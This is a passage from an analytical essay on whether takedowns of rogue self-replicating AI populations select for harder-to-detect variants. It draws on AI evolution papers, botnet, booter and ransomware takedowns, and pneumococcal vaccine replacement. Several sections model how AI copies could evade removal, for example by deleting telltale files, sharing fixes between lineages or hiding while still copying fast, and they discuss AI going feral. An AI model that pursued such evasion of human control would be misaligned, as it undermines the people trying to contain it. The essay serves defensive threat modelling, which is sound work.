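Choosing targets by their effect on the survivors makes sense only if takedowns can noticeably change the mix of copies, and there are reasons to doubt that they can. Copies of an AI may be too alike for it to matter which ones survive. Where copies do differ, the mix may change too slowly to affect how an outbreak ends. And as long as people decide which AIs to copy, natural selection has little influence. Defenders who accepted any of these arguments would remove whichever copies were easiest to reach.

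### Exact copies do not vary

A rogue AI that spreads by copying its weights produces identical AIs. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that such an AI replicates but cannot evolve. To see what evolution would require, Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce with errors.

Each of these models can print a short program that serves as its genome. When a computer runs the program, it trains a new model from scratch to print the same program. The new model sometimes prints a wrong character, and its offspring inherit the mistake. The first model had about 1.2 million parameters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies and the rest were broken, because almost any wrong character stops a program from working. Hintze then added comments to the program, which the computer ignores, so that some errors would do no harm. One model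 with a harmless error passed it on to all 20 of its offspring.

Selection could also improve these models. Hintze started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Every model had the same budget of computing power, so models that needed less of it for training could produce more offspring. After 16 generations, the working models copied themselves exactly 92% of the time, mainly because of two mutations that had spread through the whole population.

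Replicating efficiently is an advantage only if the copies work. In an earlier run, Hintze selected parents only by how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places, but none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Another of Hintze's experiments gives this view its best support. In it, models copied their weights directly and changed a few at random, which avoided the computation that training requires. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as errors piled up. Twelve survived because they had lost the instruction that made the random changes. A model without that instruction copies itself exactly, so it has no broken offspring and outcompetes models that still mutate. Its descendants also copy themselves exactly and stop evolving. Selection could remove copying errors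 from a rogue AI in the same way.

A capable AI would have little reason to give up exact copying, since copying its file preserves all of its performance. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial-grade model, teach an untrained copy of itself. After about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the student had recovered roughly a third of its teacher's above-chance performance on standard tests.

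If every rogue copy were identical and stayed that way, takedowns could not produce resistance, because the resistant minority that worries Müller and colleagues would have to exist from the start. A detection rule that worked on one copy would work on all of them, and any that survived would do so because of luck or the machine they were running on.

### Selection among copies that already differ

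Selection can act on variants that already exist, without new mutations. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) restates a result that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A copy's fitness is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. Fisher's result is that, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness.

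For example, if half the copies leave 2 copies each and half leave 1.5, the average is 1.75 and the variance is 0.0625. The average therefore rises by about 0.036 in one generation, as the better copiers' share grows from 50% to 57% without any copy changing. This continues until only the fittest of the original variants remains.

People have already produced many variants. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many are fine-tuned, which means that somebody trained an existing model further. Models in the same family tend to resemble each other, but their traits change from parent to offspring. Some of the traits they tracked, such as a model's licence, would make no difference to a takedown. But rogue AIs built on different models would probably also differ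 in size and speed.

Copies with identical weights can also differ in their instructions. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether competition changes the instructions that agents inherit. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried the same arithmetic problem. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced.

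The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors and having Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The agents did not know the payment rules or how well they were doing, so they could not plan around either. An agent in the token market that used the initial average of 309 tokens a round would go bankrupt in its fifth round.

| Averages over ten runs | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
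|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market, agents replaced at random | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The comparison group without a market matters because rewriting prompts might itself have made the agents more careful. It may have done so to some extent, although the changes in that group were not statistically significant. But this cannot explain why accuracy fell in the token market, where the surviving prompts were instructions to answer quickly and show no working. Agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, so selection for short answers increased mistakes even though wrong answers were never rewarded. Takedowns could likewise change traits that defenders had never considered, if those traits were linked to the ones that made copies easier to detect.

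In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened when the researchers replaced agents at random.

Instructions also tolerated changes far better than Hintze's programs did. Pilgrim and colleagues generated 1,751 evolved prompts, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round. A rogue AI's instructions and notes could therefore vary a lot without breaking it.

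However, the researchers created that variation themselves by requesting the rewrites. A rogue AI that copied its instructions word for word would not vary in this way. Its stored notes are a more likely source of differences, since the small models in Anthropic's experiments left notes for later copies without anyone rewriting them. No one knows whether such notes would make some copies harder to remove.

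### How long selection takes

Even between variants that differ, selection can be slow. In the two-lineage model, the logarithm of the ratio between their shares changes by the selection coefficient s each day, so going from a share of p₀ to a share of p₁ takes T days:

T = (1/s) × ln{[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]}

A variant that rises from 1% to 99% of the population goes from 1/99 as numerous as its rival to 99 times as numerous, a 9,801-fold change in the ratio. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so with a growth-rate advantage of 0.05 a day, the change takes 9.19/0.05, or about 184 days. Doubling the advantage would halve the time.

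An outbreak could be decided long before that. A population that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, and in that time a fast copier with this advantage would rise only from 1% to about 4% of the population. So in the first few weeks, the total number of copies matters far more than how many of them are fast. Defenders who expected to finish within a month could reasonably ignore selection for copying speed.

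They could not ignore selection by the takedowns themselves, which can be much faster. A sweep that removes 90% of one variant and none of another changes the ratio between them tenfold in a day. Four such sweeps would take the untouched variant from 1% of the population to 99%.

| Removed in one sweep | Change in the ratio between the variants | Time for a growth advantage of 0.05 a day to do the same |
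|---|---|---|
| 50% of one, none of the other | 2-fold | 14 days |
| 90% of one, none of the other | 10-fold | 46 days |
| 90% of one, 80% of the other | 2-fold | 14 days |
| 99% of one, 90% of the other | 10-fold | 46 days |
| 90% of both | none | – |

As the fourth row shows, a sweep that removes 99% of one variant and 90% of another leaves 1% of the first and 10% of the second. Small differences in removal rates affect the mix of survivors more when the sweep is more thorough. The slowness of selection is therefore a good reason not to worry about small differences in copying speed, but it doesn't justify ignoring differences in how easily defenders can remove copies.

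### Deliberate redesign

Selection may also be slow compared with redesign. Someone running a rogue AI could write a new version and send it to every copy the same day, or the AI could rewrite its own files. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that AI may change through large leaps that people or AI systems design from scratch. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, so lineages mix. Large leaps and borrowing both weaken natural selection, which works best on small changes that pass from parent to offspring.

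If rogue lineages shared improvements in this way, removing the lineage that first evaded a detection rule would not remove the method, because other lineages would already have it.

In Harris's model, each AI program designs its successors, with some designs more likely than others. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, and a lineage never returns to a design it has left. Biological mutations, by contrast, are mostly small and random, and later mutations can reverse them. A program's fitness in the model is the amount of computing power that people give its descendants.

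Under these assumptions, fitness need not rise over time. In the simplest counterexample, every program designs only one successor, which is slightly less fit than the program that designed it. Selection has no alternatives to act on, and fitness can fall towards zero.

A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants reproduce, which Harris measures with a *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. If a program leaves three copies of a new design, and each copy only replaces itself from then on, the lineage still has three members after five generations. A program that leaves two copies, and whose successors all do the same, has 32. Defenders who targeted the first lineage because it grew faster at the start would have chosen the one that was about to stop growing.

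Harris also proves that fitness does approach the highest level the population can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Hintze argues that exact copying ends evolution, while in Harris's model it lets a population keep a good design after finding one. These claims are compatible because redesign can supply the variety that exact copying lacks.

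Applying the theory to rogue AI takes some care, because people control reproduction in Harris's model, whereas defenders against a rogue AI would control only some of the losses. The model also leaves out AIs that change their designs in response to what people do, as a rogue AI might do to avoid takedowns.

The choice of target can matter even if rogue AIs change mainly through redesign and little through natural selection. Redesign could outpace selection. If half the copies deleted a telltale file the day after the first takedowns, the share without it would jump from zero to a half, even if defenders had removed hardly any copies. But the copies would have deleted that file because defenders were looking for it. If defenders had looked for something the AI could not easily change, such as the heavy network traffic needed to move a large model, deleting the file would not have helped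 the copies avoid detection.

### Breeding and going feral

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued that competition between AI systems would favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich's main reply is that people breed AI much as they breed dogs, so selection favours whatever the selector wants. Breeders made many dogs docile by killing aggressive animals or not letting them breed, and AI companies similarly try to weed out models that disobey or deceive. Competition does not have to undermine this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety.

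The argument depends on people controlling how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, and that this would be dangerous. A rogue population is feral by definition, so the argument cannot show that selection would matter little within it. The argument is more relevant to whether such a population will ever exist and what traits its first members would have. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent feral AIs might escape blind selection by planning their own evolution, but that is another form of redesign.

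Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeders will stay in control. Boudry quotes their objection that anyone can cheaply copy and modify an open model, so no single breeder decides which versions spread. He replies that thousands of independent breeders produced the many kinds of dog, and this was still domestication. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises another of their objections, that farmers mostly bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may erode that control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control.

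Müller and colleagues argue in their formal reply that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a farmer can usually recapture a bull he has misjudged, while a developer cannot recall the copies of an open model.

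Boudry accepts that eradication efforts would select for evasion, but he expects a continuing contest and no catastrophe. The author of a new computer virus gains a temporary advantage, then defenders catch up, usually long before the virus has reached every computer. This has gone on for decades without a disaster on the scale that people fear from AI. Boudry also expects obedient AIs to help hunt down feral ones, and he adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts.

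The history of viruses is reasonable evidence that defenders can keep up with human programmers. It is weaker evidence about natural selection because, as Boudry and Friederich note, most computer viruses copy themselves without varying. People write most new versions, at a human pace. An AI that could redesign itself might give defenders much less time to respond.

Müller and colleagues reply that when society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst case that experts consider credible. Boudry objects that such precaution has done harm before, for instance by holding back nuclear power and so prolonging deadly air pollution from fossil fuels. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

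Targeting would still matter in a long contest without a catastrophe, because defenders would be choosing targets for years and each choice would affect which copies they faced next.

### When the targeting rule matters

The choice of targets changes which variants survive only if copies differ in ways that their descendants inherit, and if takedowns remove some variants at a higher rate than others. The size of the effect also depends on how long the variants stay different.

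Suppose two variants copy themselves equally fast, but defenders remove one at a rate of 0.10 a day and the other at 0.05. If every copy installs the same update once a week, the variants become identical again after seven days. By then the ratio between them has changed by a factor of only 1.4, enough to take the variant removed more slowly from 50% of the population to 59%. If the difference lasts six months, the ratio changes about 8,000-fold.

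Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine the whole system around an AI model as well as the model itself. For a rogue AI, defenders could start by comparing copies captured a few weeks apart to see whether descendants still carried the feature that distinguished their ancestors. Finding out whether takedowns favoured that feature would be harder, because defenders would also need to estimate how many copies they had missed.

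## What grows back after the largest target is removed

Police and security companies have been taking down criminal software for two decades, and researchers have measured what followed some of those takedowns. Their measurements help show whether defenders go for the largest target and whether something else takes its place. They are much less useful for judging whether the replacement copies itself faster or slower, because hardly anyone recorded that.

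### How defenders choose

Since 2005, Microsoft has offered Windows users the free Malicious Software Removal Tool, which deletes selected families of malware. Microsoft says the tool is meant to remove "prevalent malware", so common families are the likely candidates. In August 2007, the company's researchers decided to add Storm, a botnet they called Nuwar. Microsoft's *New stats from our anti-malware team on Storm, other malware* gives prevalence as the reason.

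Storm was in the news at the time, but other malware was more common. In the first nine days, the updated tool removed Storm from 274,372 machines, about 11% of the 2.6 million it cleaned. It removed two other families, Renos and Zlob, from 668,362 and 664,258 machines, or about 26% each. Jeff Williams of Microsoft remarked on a security mailing list in January 2008 that people talked far less about these two than about Storm. Defenders who could target only one family and chose it by the headlines would have picked the wrong one. Microsoft didn't have to choose, because the tool removes every family on its list.

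The number of machines cleaned was also a poor guide to the damage done to Storm. On the first day the tool cleaned about 91,000 machines, and one researcher's data suggested Storm lost a fifth of its capacity for DDoS attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The tool then cleaned about 180,000 more machines, but the data did not show a further drop in that capacity. Storm's operators had released a new version immediately. Microsoft also thought the machines cleaned later were mostly home computers that had done little of the botnet's work.

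According to IT Business, the tool removed Storm from more than 291,000 machines in September 2007, about 90,000 in October, and about 100,000 in each of the next two months. Kuo, a Microsoft researcher, said the operators eventually gave up. They may have, but steady removals of about 100,000 a month are weak evidence that the botnet was shrinking, because Storm could have been infecting new machines about as fast as the tool cleaned old ones.

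Police have ranked their targets more systematically. In December 2022, an international operation targeted booters, which are websites that carry out DDoS attacks for a few dollars a month. Beforehand, researchers visited every active booter each Monday and ranked the largest by the number of attacks each site reported. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) says the aim was to take down the largest booter and as many other "capable and visible" ones as possible. But the police also needed evidence and legal power, so they left one booter alone because the researchers' test attack on their own equipment had failed, and another because its servers and domain names were outside the United States.

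The targets were similarly mixed in March 2026, when American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets of routers, cameras and other household devices. Prosecutors attributed more than 200,000 attacks to Aisuru, at least 90,000 to JackSkid, more than 25,000 to Kimwolf and about 1,000 to Mossad, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The US Defense Department's investigators carried out the seizures because the botnets had attacked the department's internet addresses, which may help explain why a botnet as small as Mossad was included.

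Even the size of the largest botnet, Aisuru, was uncertain. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that its recent attacks had used about 300,000 devices, and later that month that it had spread to at least 700,000. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated between one and four million. Aisuru was so far ahead of its rivals that the uncertainty probably didn't affect which botnet ranked first. Defenders facing two rogue AI lineages of similar size could easily misjudge which was larger.

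Defenders tend to go for large targets, but they also favour those that are famous, have attacked somebody powerful, or are within reach of a court.

### Three malware operations after a takedown

In *Marked for Disruption* (2021), Ife, Shen and colleagues tracked three malware operations, Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, using data on file downloads that 12 million customers of the security company Symantec had agreed to share. They sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016, which gave them 81.5 million downloads. They chose these three operations because police had acted against each of them, or against a close partner, during that year. They measured each operation's activity but not its share of all malware, so it is unclear how dominant any of the three had been.

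In the autumn of 2015, police ran a "sinkhole" for 60 days against Dridex, malware that stole banking passwords, redirecting traffic intended for the criminals' servers. Dridex still grew, using more and more web addresses and servers in as many as 35 countries until the end of February 2016, and then declined about as quickly. Ife and colleagues could not establish why it grew. The operators may have been retaliating, or the sinkhole may have covered different servers from the ones that distributed the malware.

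Dorkbot lost servers to a seizure in December 2015. Its network activity dropped briefly, but the number of downloads hardly changed. It was the hardest of the three to detect, because it replaced nearly all its files every week. It already did this before the seizure, so a researcher who looked only at the aftermath could easily have mistaken it for a response.

Upatre was malware used mainly to install Dyre, a program that stole banking details. After Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in November 2015, Upatre's activity fell for about five weeks. The number of web addresses it used rose again in mid-April, five months after the arrests. By then it had largely stopped using email services and relied on automatically generated addresses, and many more kinds of malware were helping to install it.

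Ife and colleagues conclude that botnet operators tend to move elsewhere after a takedown and sometimes openly defy it. They do not claim that the takedowns caused everything that followed, and they warn of survivorship bias, since the botnets that police choose to attack may differ from the rest. They cite an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues of spam from internet providers, in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks and the effects of equipment seizures lasted longest.

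A small minority of files accounted for most downloads, so they suggest that defenders concentrate on detecting these "super binaries", which amounts to targeting the most common variant. This would help most if the super binaries stayed in use for a long time. Up to 60% of Dridex's files and 80% of Upatre's disappeared from one week to the next. If the super binaries changed as quickly, a rule that recognised one exact file would soon be useless.

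### Booters

Police have seized large groups of booters several times, which comes close to repeating an experiment. In December 2018, they seized 15 domain names. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, found that one of the affected booters had registered a spare domain six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, the spare was among the million most popular sites, and customers' old passwords still worked. Attack volumes recovered within weeks, and the large booters that remained took over much of the business.

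In the larger December 2022 operation, the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them in less than 19 hours, but their new sites got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Vu and colleagues also found in four datasets that attacks fell by 20% to 40%. The fall lasted six weeks at most, and some of it may have been the usual dip around Christmas.

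The recovery came from new, smaller booters, none of which gained a significant share of the market. Two major booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived the whole campaign and stayed about the same size. The 2018 takedown had made the market more concentrated, whereas after the 2022 one there were more small suppliers. The same kind of action can evidently lead to either result, so there is little basis for predicting whether removing the largest AI lineage would produce one big successor or many small ones.

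A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain name in the first. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks did not measurably fall. Some operators had learned from experience. After the first wave, they typically took eight hours to get a site working once they had registered a new name; the nine hit twice took one hour the second time. The share of seized names registered through American companies also fell, from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

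The first wave had also changed which operators remained. Twenty-three of the 48 had quit, and Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed. If so, the second wave would have faced a more committed group of booter operators than the first, even if none of them had learned anything. This is the closest parallel to natural selection in the criminal cases, but it lacks inheritance, because persistent operators do not produce new operators who share their persistence.

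### LockBit and the ransomware market

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, or threaten to publish them, and demand payment. LockBit supplied the software and took a cut from the criminals who used it. It had roughly a quarter of the market in February 2024, when police from several countries seized its servers in Operation Cronos. Vu and colleagues note that it resurfaced a week later.

By that measure the takedown failed, but LockBit came back online without recovering its earlier income. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, in its review of ransomware in 2024, estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% between the first and second halves of the year. Ransom payments to all gangs fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Operation Cronos does not account for the whole decline, because BlackCat, another leading gang, shut itself down in March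 2024 after apparently cheating one of its partners.

No gang quickly took over the business the two had lost. Smaller groups and criminals working alone took some of it, and gangs named more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year, even though they took in less money. Defenders who counted attacks would therefore have judged the removal less successful than those who counted losses.

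### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The botnets in the March 2026 operation had competed for the same household devices, so they resemble rival AI lineages more closely than booters do. In August 2025, American police arrested a man suspected of running a botnet called Rapper Bot. Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet* reports that arrests that month left as many as 95,000 devices without a controller, and that Aisuru, a competing botnet, took over more than a quarter of them.

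This matches what medical researchers call competitive release, but it explains little of Aisuru's size. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000 devices, which is only 8% of the lowest estimate of Aisuru's size that October. Aisuru was already growing rapidly before the arrest.

In October 2025, Aisuru's operators used it to launch Kimwolf, a variant that could infect devices behind a home router, which were previously out of reach. The security firm Synthient published details of the weakness Kimwolf exploited on 2 January 2026. KrebsOnSecurity reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets copied its method and competed with it for devices. When the seizures took place on 19 March, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices between them.

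The number of very large attacks is the best available measure of what happened next. The table combines figures from SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) with a later count by Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from such attacks.

| Quarter | Attacks above one terabit per second |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 219 |
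| January to March 2026 (seizures on 19 March) | 130 |
| April to June 2026 | 805 |
| July to September 2026 | 251 |

Cloudflare suggests that the drop in the last quarter may reflect the March seizures, but the timing makes this doubtful. The number of large attacks rose sixfold in the three months after the seizures, and even after the drop it was higher than in either of the two quarters before April. Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year mentions a separate operation against booters in 21 countries, which could also have contributed to the later decline.

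Smaller attacks became more common. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks between July and September 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% were less than a thousandth of the size of those in the table. Its summary of the quarter was "More swarms, fewer giants". However, in early September, Woollacott (2026) reported almost the opposite in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, with fewer but more intense attacks. Vu and colleagues had found that organisations get different pictures of DDoS attacks because they see different parts of the internet, which may also explain this disagreement.

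FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reported a new challenger the day after the seizures, and Cloudflare later named two more variants, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. Kimwolf also survived in a new version. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* explains that its attacks imitate ordinary web browser traffic and that it looks up its command servers through a public blockchain, so police have no company they could order to remove the address.

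That version is harder to detect and take down. It was already active in February, before the March seizures. According to Unit 42, the research team that analysed it, the developers were responding to attempts to take down their servers in December 2025. CyberScoop says it is unclear whether the original operators built it or someone else used the famous name.

Some successors have also turned to work that draws less attention than record-breaking attacks. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet that uses its devices as relays, which let other criminals disguise where their traffic comes from. Aisuru's operators had made the same change by October 2025, months before the seizures, because renting out relays was profitable, so Evooo1Bot's use of relays does not show that the takedown favoured discretion.

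### Displacement by people who plan

In each of these cases, the people running the software decided how to respond. Storm's operators wrote an update, booter owners bought new domain names, and Kimwolf's developers redesigned its command system. Criminologists call this displacement, which Ife and colleagues define as a change in an offender's behaviour to get around an intervention or find other targets. It differs from natural selection because the operators chose the changes.

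Deliberate changes like these can outpace selection, and operators who have some warning can make them before the takedown begins. Dridex's operators probably had warning, because police arrested one of them in August 2015, before the long sinkhole began.

A botnet also depends on command servers, a weak point that an independent AI population would lack. Police who seize those servers can disable the whole network without visiting the infected devices, which remain infected, sometimes for years. Vu and colleagues mention Conficker, a botnet that still had millions of infected machines years after defenders cut off its commands.

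The relevance of the criminal cases to rogue AI also depends on how well the AI can plan. Copies that could notice a takedown, work out what had given them away and send each other a fix would behave much like a botnet that could do its operators' work itself. Copies that could not do this would be better compared to organisms that cannot tell what is killing them.

### Vaccines against the commonest pneumococci

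The closest biological parallel is vaccination against the pneumococcus, a bacterium that lives harmlessly in the noses and throats of many young children but sometimes invades the blood or the lining of the brain. Its outer coat of sugars comes in more than 90 forms, known as serotypes. In 2000 the United States introduced a vaccine against seven of them, which together caused most of the serious pneumococcal disease in young American children. The vaccine trains the immune system to recognise the coat as a signature, so which bacteria it targets doesn't depend on how fast they multiply.

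Researchers measure the results by carriage and invasive disease. Carriage is the share of people with the bacterium in their nose or throat, whether or not they are ill. Invasive disease is the number who fall seriously ill when the bacterium spreads to parts of the body that are normally free of bacteria.

Pneumococcal carriage hardly fell after vaccination. Huang, Platt and colleagues (2005), in *Post-PCV7 Changes in Colonizing Pneumococcal Serotypes*, swabbed young children in 16 Massachusetts communities in 2001 and 2004. In each year, roughly a quarter of the children carried pneumococci. The seven vaccine serotypes fell from 36% of the bacteria found to 14%, while unrelated serotypes rose from 34% to 55%. Weinberger, Malley and Lipsitch (2011), in *Serotype replacement in disease after pneumococcal vaccination*, reviewed studies from many countries and found the same pattern, with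 little or no net change in how many people carried the bacterium.

*Sustained Reductions in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in the Era of Conjugate Vaccine* (Pilishvili, Lexau and colleagues, 2010) compared American rates of the disease in 1998–99 and 2007. Across all ages and serotypes, the rate fell from 24.4 to 13.5 cases per 100,000 people a year. Cases from the serotypes the vaccine covered fell from 15.5 to 1.0. Cases from serotype 19A, which it did not cover, rose from 0.8 to 2.7, and those from the other uncovered serotypes rose from 6.1 to 7.9. These increases offset only about a quarter of the drop in cases from the covered serotypes.

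Replacement was nearly complete in carriage but only partial in disease. Weinberger and colleagues say a likely reason is that many of the serotypes that moved in are less likely to invade the body of a child who carries them. This is partly because the vaccine's designers chose which serotypes to target based on the disease they caused, so the ones left over were, on average, less dangerous per carrier.

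The same could be true of takedowns. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 rogue copies belong to a lineage that does five times as much harm per copy as the rest. If defenders eliminate it and the less harmful rivals fill every vacant machine, the population returns to its original size but total harm falls by about 70%. Defenders who target the most numerous lineage without considering harm can't count on this result, and might increase total harm if the replacements do more damage per copy.

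The benefit is not guaranteed to last, either. England and Wales introduced the seven-serotype vaccine in 2006 and a 13-serotype vaccine in 2010. Ladhani, Collins and colleagues (2018) found in *Rapid increase in non-vaccine serotypes causing invasive pneumococcal disease* that disease from serotypes the vaccines didn't cover rose quickly after 2013–14. Total invasive disease in 2016–17 was still 37% below its level before the first vaccine, but higher than it had been a few years earlier.

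### Which lineages fill the gap

Removing the vaccine serotypes left an opening for dozens of others, but only some of them expanded. Corander, Fraser and colleagues (2017) tried to explain which ones by comparing bacterial genomes from four populations in different countries (*Frequency-dependent selection in vaccine-associated pneumococcal population dynamics*). The populations contained different lineages, yet many genes that only some pneumococci carry were about equally common in all four. After vaccination began, the mix of lineages changed substantially, but these genes remained about as common as before.

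Corander and colleagues proposed that each such gene is most useful when it is rare. For example, a gene that helps a bacterium to compete with its neighbours may lose its value once the neighbours have it too. In their model, the number of offspring a bacterium is expected to leave is proportional to:

(1 − v) × (1 + σ)^π

Here v is the penalty from the vaccine, which is zero for a serotype the vaccine doesn't cover, and σ is the strength of frequency-dependent selection. π is the sum, over every gene the bacterium carries, of the gene's frequency before the vaccine minus its current frequency. A bacterium has a high π if it carries many genes that are now much rarer than they were before the vaccine.

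Suppose the vaccine removes so many bacteria that twenty genes each fall from 40% of the population to 30%. A strain that the vaccine doesn't cover and that carries all twenty genes has a π of 20 × 0.10, or 2. With σ at 0.05, it leaves 1.05², or about 1.10, times as many offspring as it would have if the genes had stayed at 40%. That advantage fades as the strain spreads and the genes become common again.

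When fitted to three sets of genomes, the model reproduced the main changes after vaccination, including which lineages stayed stable and how others replaced those the vaccine had removed. A good fit does not prove that the mechanism is right, since something else could keep the genes near their old frequencies. If the mechanism is right, the lineages most likely to expand are those that carry the lost lineages' genes but have a different coat.

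The frequency dependence in this model comes from the bacteria's surroundings, not from the vaccine, which affects a covered serotype equally whether it is rare or common. Nobody has tested this, but a rogue AI population might have a similar structure if different lineages specialised in different devices. Removing a lineage that ran mainly on TV boxes would then favour whichever remaining lineage used them best, even if another lineage copied itself faster elsewhere.

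### How fast the successors copy

None of these studies measured the copying rate of the target and its successor in the same way. Ife and colleagues counted downloads and servers, Vu and colleagues counted attacks and website visits, and the pneumococcal studies counted carriers and patients. A successor may have succeeded only because it had a vacancy to fill or an unfamiliar signature, so its success does not show how fast it copies.

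Defenders also cannot tell from the recovery time alone whether one fast-growing lineage or many slower ones replaced the copies they removed. Suppose they remove a lineage of 400 copies, and other lineages make up the loss within six weeks. If all the replacements came from one lineage that began with 10 copies, it must have grown at an exponential rate of about 0.088 a day. If forty lineages with 10 copies each contributed equally, each needed to grow at only about 0.017 a day, about a fifth as fast.

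A rogue AI population can recover completely even after a takedown that did restrain fast copiers, because a slower lineage can fill the vacant machines if it has long enough. A population that has fallen to a tenth of its former size and has plenty of room recovers in 23 days at a growth rate of 0.10 a day and in 46 days at 0.05. It reaches the same size either way, but the slower growth gives defenders more than three extra weeks. They will gain as much again after the next takedown if the slower lineage is still the main one.

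Kimwolf is the clearest example of a faster successor, but its speed cannot have resulted from removing the leader, Aisuru. CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf spread "like wildfire" once its operators found a way into home networks. They found it months before anyone seized Aisuru's servers, while Aisuru was still the dominant botnet. Synthient's disclosure of the weakness Kimwolf relied on slowed it at least a little.

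To learn whether removing the largest lineage favours slow or fast copiers, researchers would need to count how many new infections each existing infection caused per day, for every major lineage, before and after the takedown. Botnet researchers could collect this data now, since many already run decoy devices that record which botnets try to infect them. They would also have to distinguish lineages that had become faster at copying themselves from those that merely had more vacant machines to find.

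## Whether detection favours slower copying or better hiding

A variant can lower its risk of takedown by copying less, which gives defenders fewer chances to notice it, or by becoming harder to notice while copying about as fast as before. The survivors will copy more slowly if takedowns favour the first change, but if takedowns favour the second, they will still copy fast and defenders will find fewer of them.

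Predictions about rogue AI sometimes treat slower copying and better hiding as the same trait. In *Darwin's LLMs*, Turtel expects natural selection to favour stealth in escaped AIs, and counts as stealth both using few resources and replicating slowly enough to avoid an investigation. But a variant that can hide with little effort gains little by copying more slowly.

### What hiding has to cost

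The table gives illustrative daily rates for three variants.

| Variant | Growth before takedowns | Losses to takedowns | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud fast copier | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Slower copier | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Hidden fast copier | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The slower copier's growth rate is 0.07 a day lower than the loud one's and its loss rate is 0.06 lower, so it does slightly worse overall. The hidden copier has the same reduction in losses, but its growth rate is only 0.02 lower. If hidden copiers started as 1% of an otherwise loud population, they would make up half of it after about 115 days.

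The hidden copier and the slower one lose copies at the same rate, so the hidden one falls behind only if hiding cuts its growth below 0.08 a day. That is a reduction of more than 0.07 a day, or nearly half the loud copier's growth. Even then, the slower copier would still trail the loud one unless defenders also removed loud copies at more than 0.11 a day.

Defenders can change this by getting better at finding hidden copies. If they removed hidden copies at a rate of 0.07 a day instead of 0.04, restraint would work better than hiding once hiding slowed copying by more than 0.04 a day. If hiding still slowed copying by only 0.02 a day, restraint would work better only if defenders removed hidden copies at more than 0.09 a day, almost as fast as loud ones.

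A variant could both hide and copy more slowly, as Turtel expects, but one that already hides well has little to gain from slowing down. The hidden copier loses only 0.04 a day to takedowns, so slowing its growth by 0.07 a day would leave it worse off even if defenders never found another copy. A small slowdown might still help if it greatly reduced the chance of detection.

Nobody has measured how much hiding hinders a self-copying AI, but biologists have some idea of how much it hinders a bacterium and a parasite that both evaded the tests doctors relied on.

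### The chlamydia that some Swedish laboratories missed

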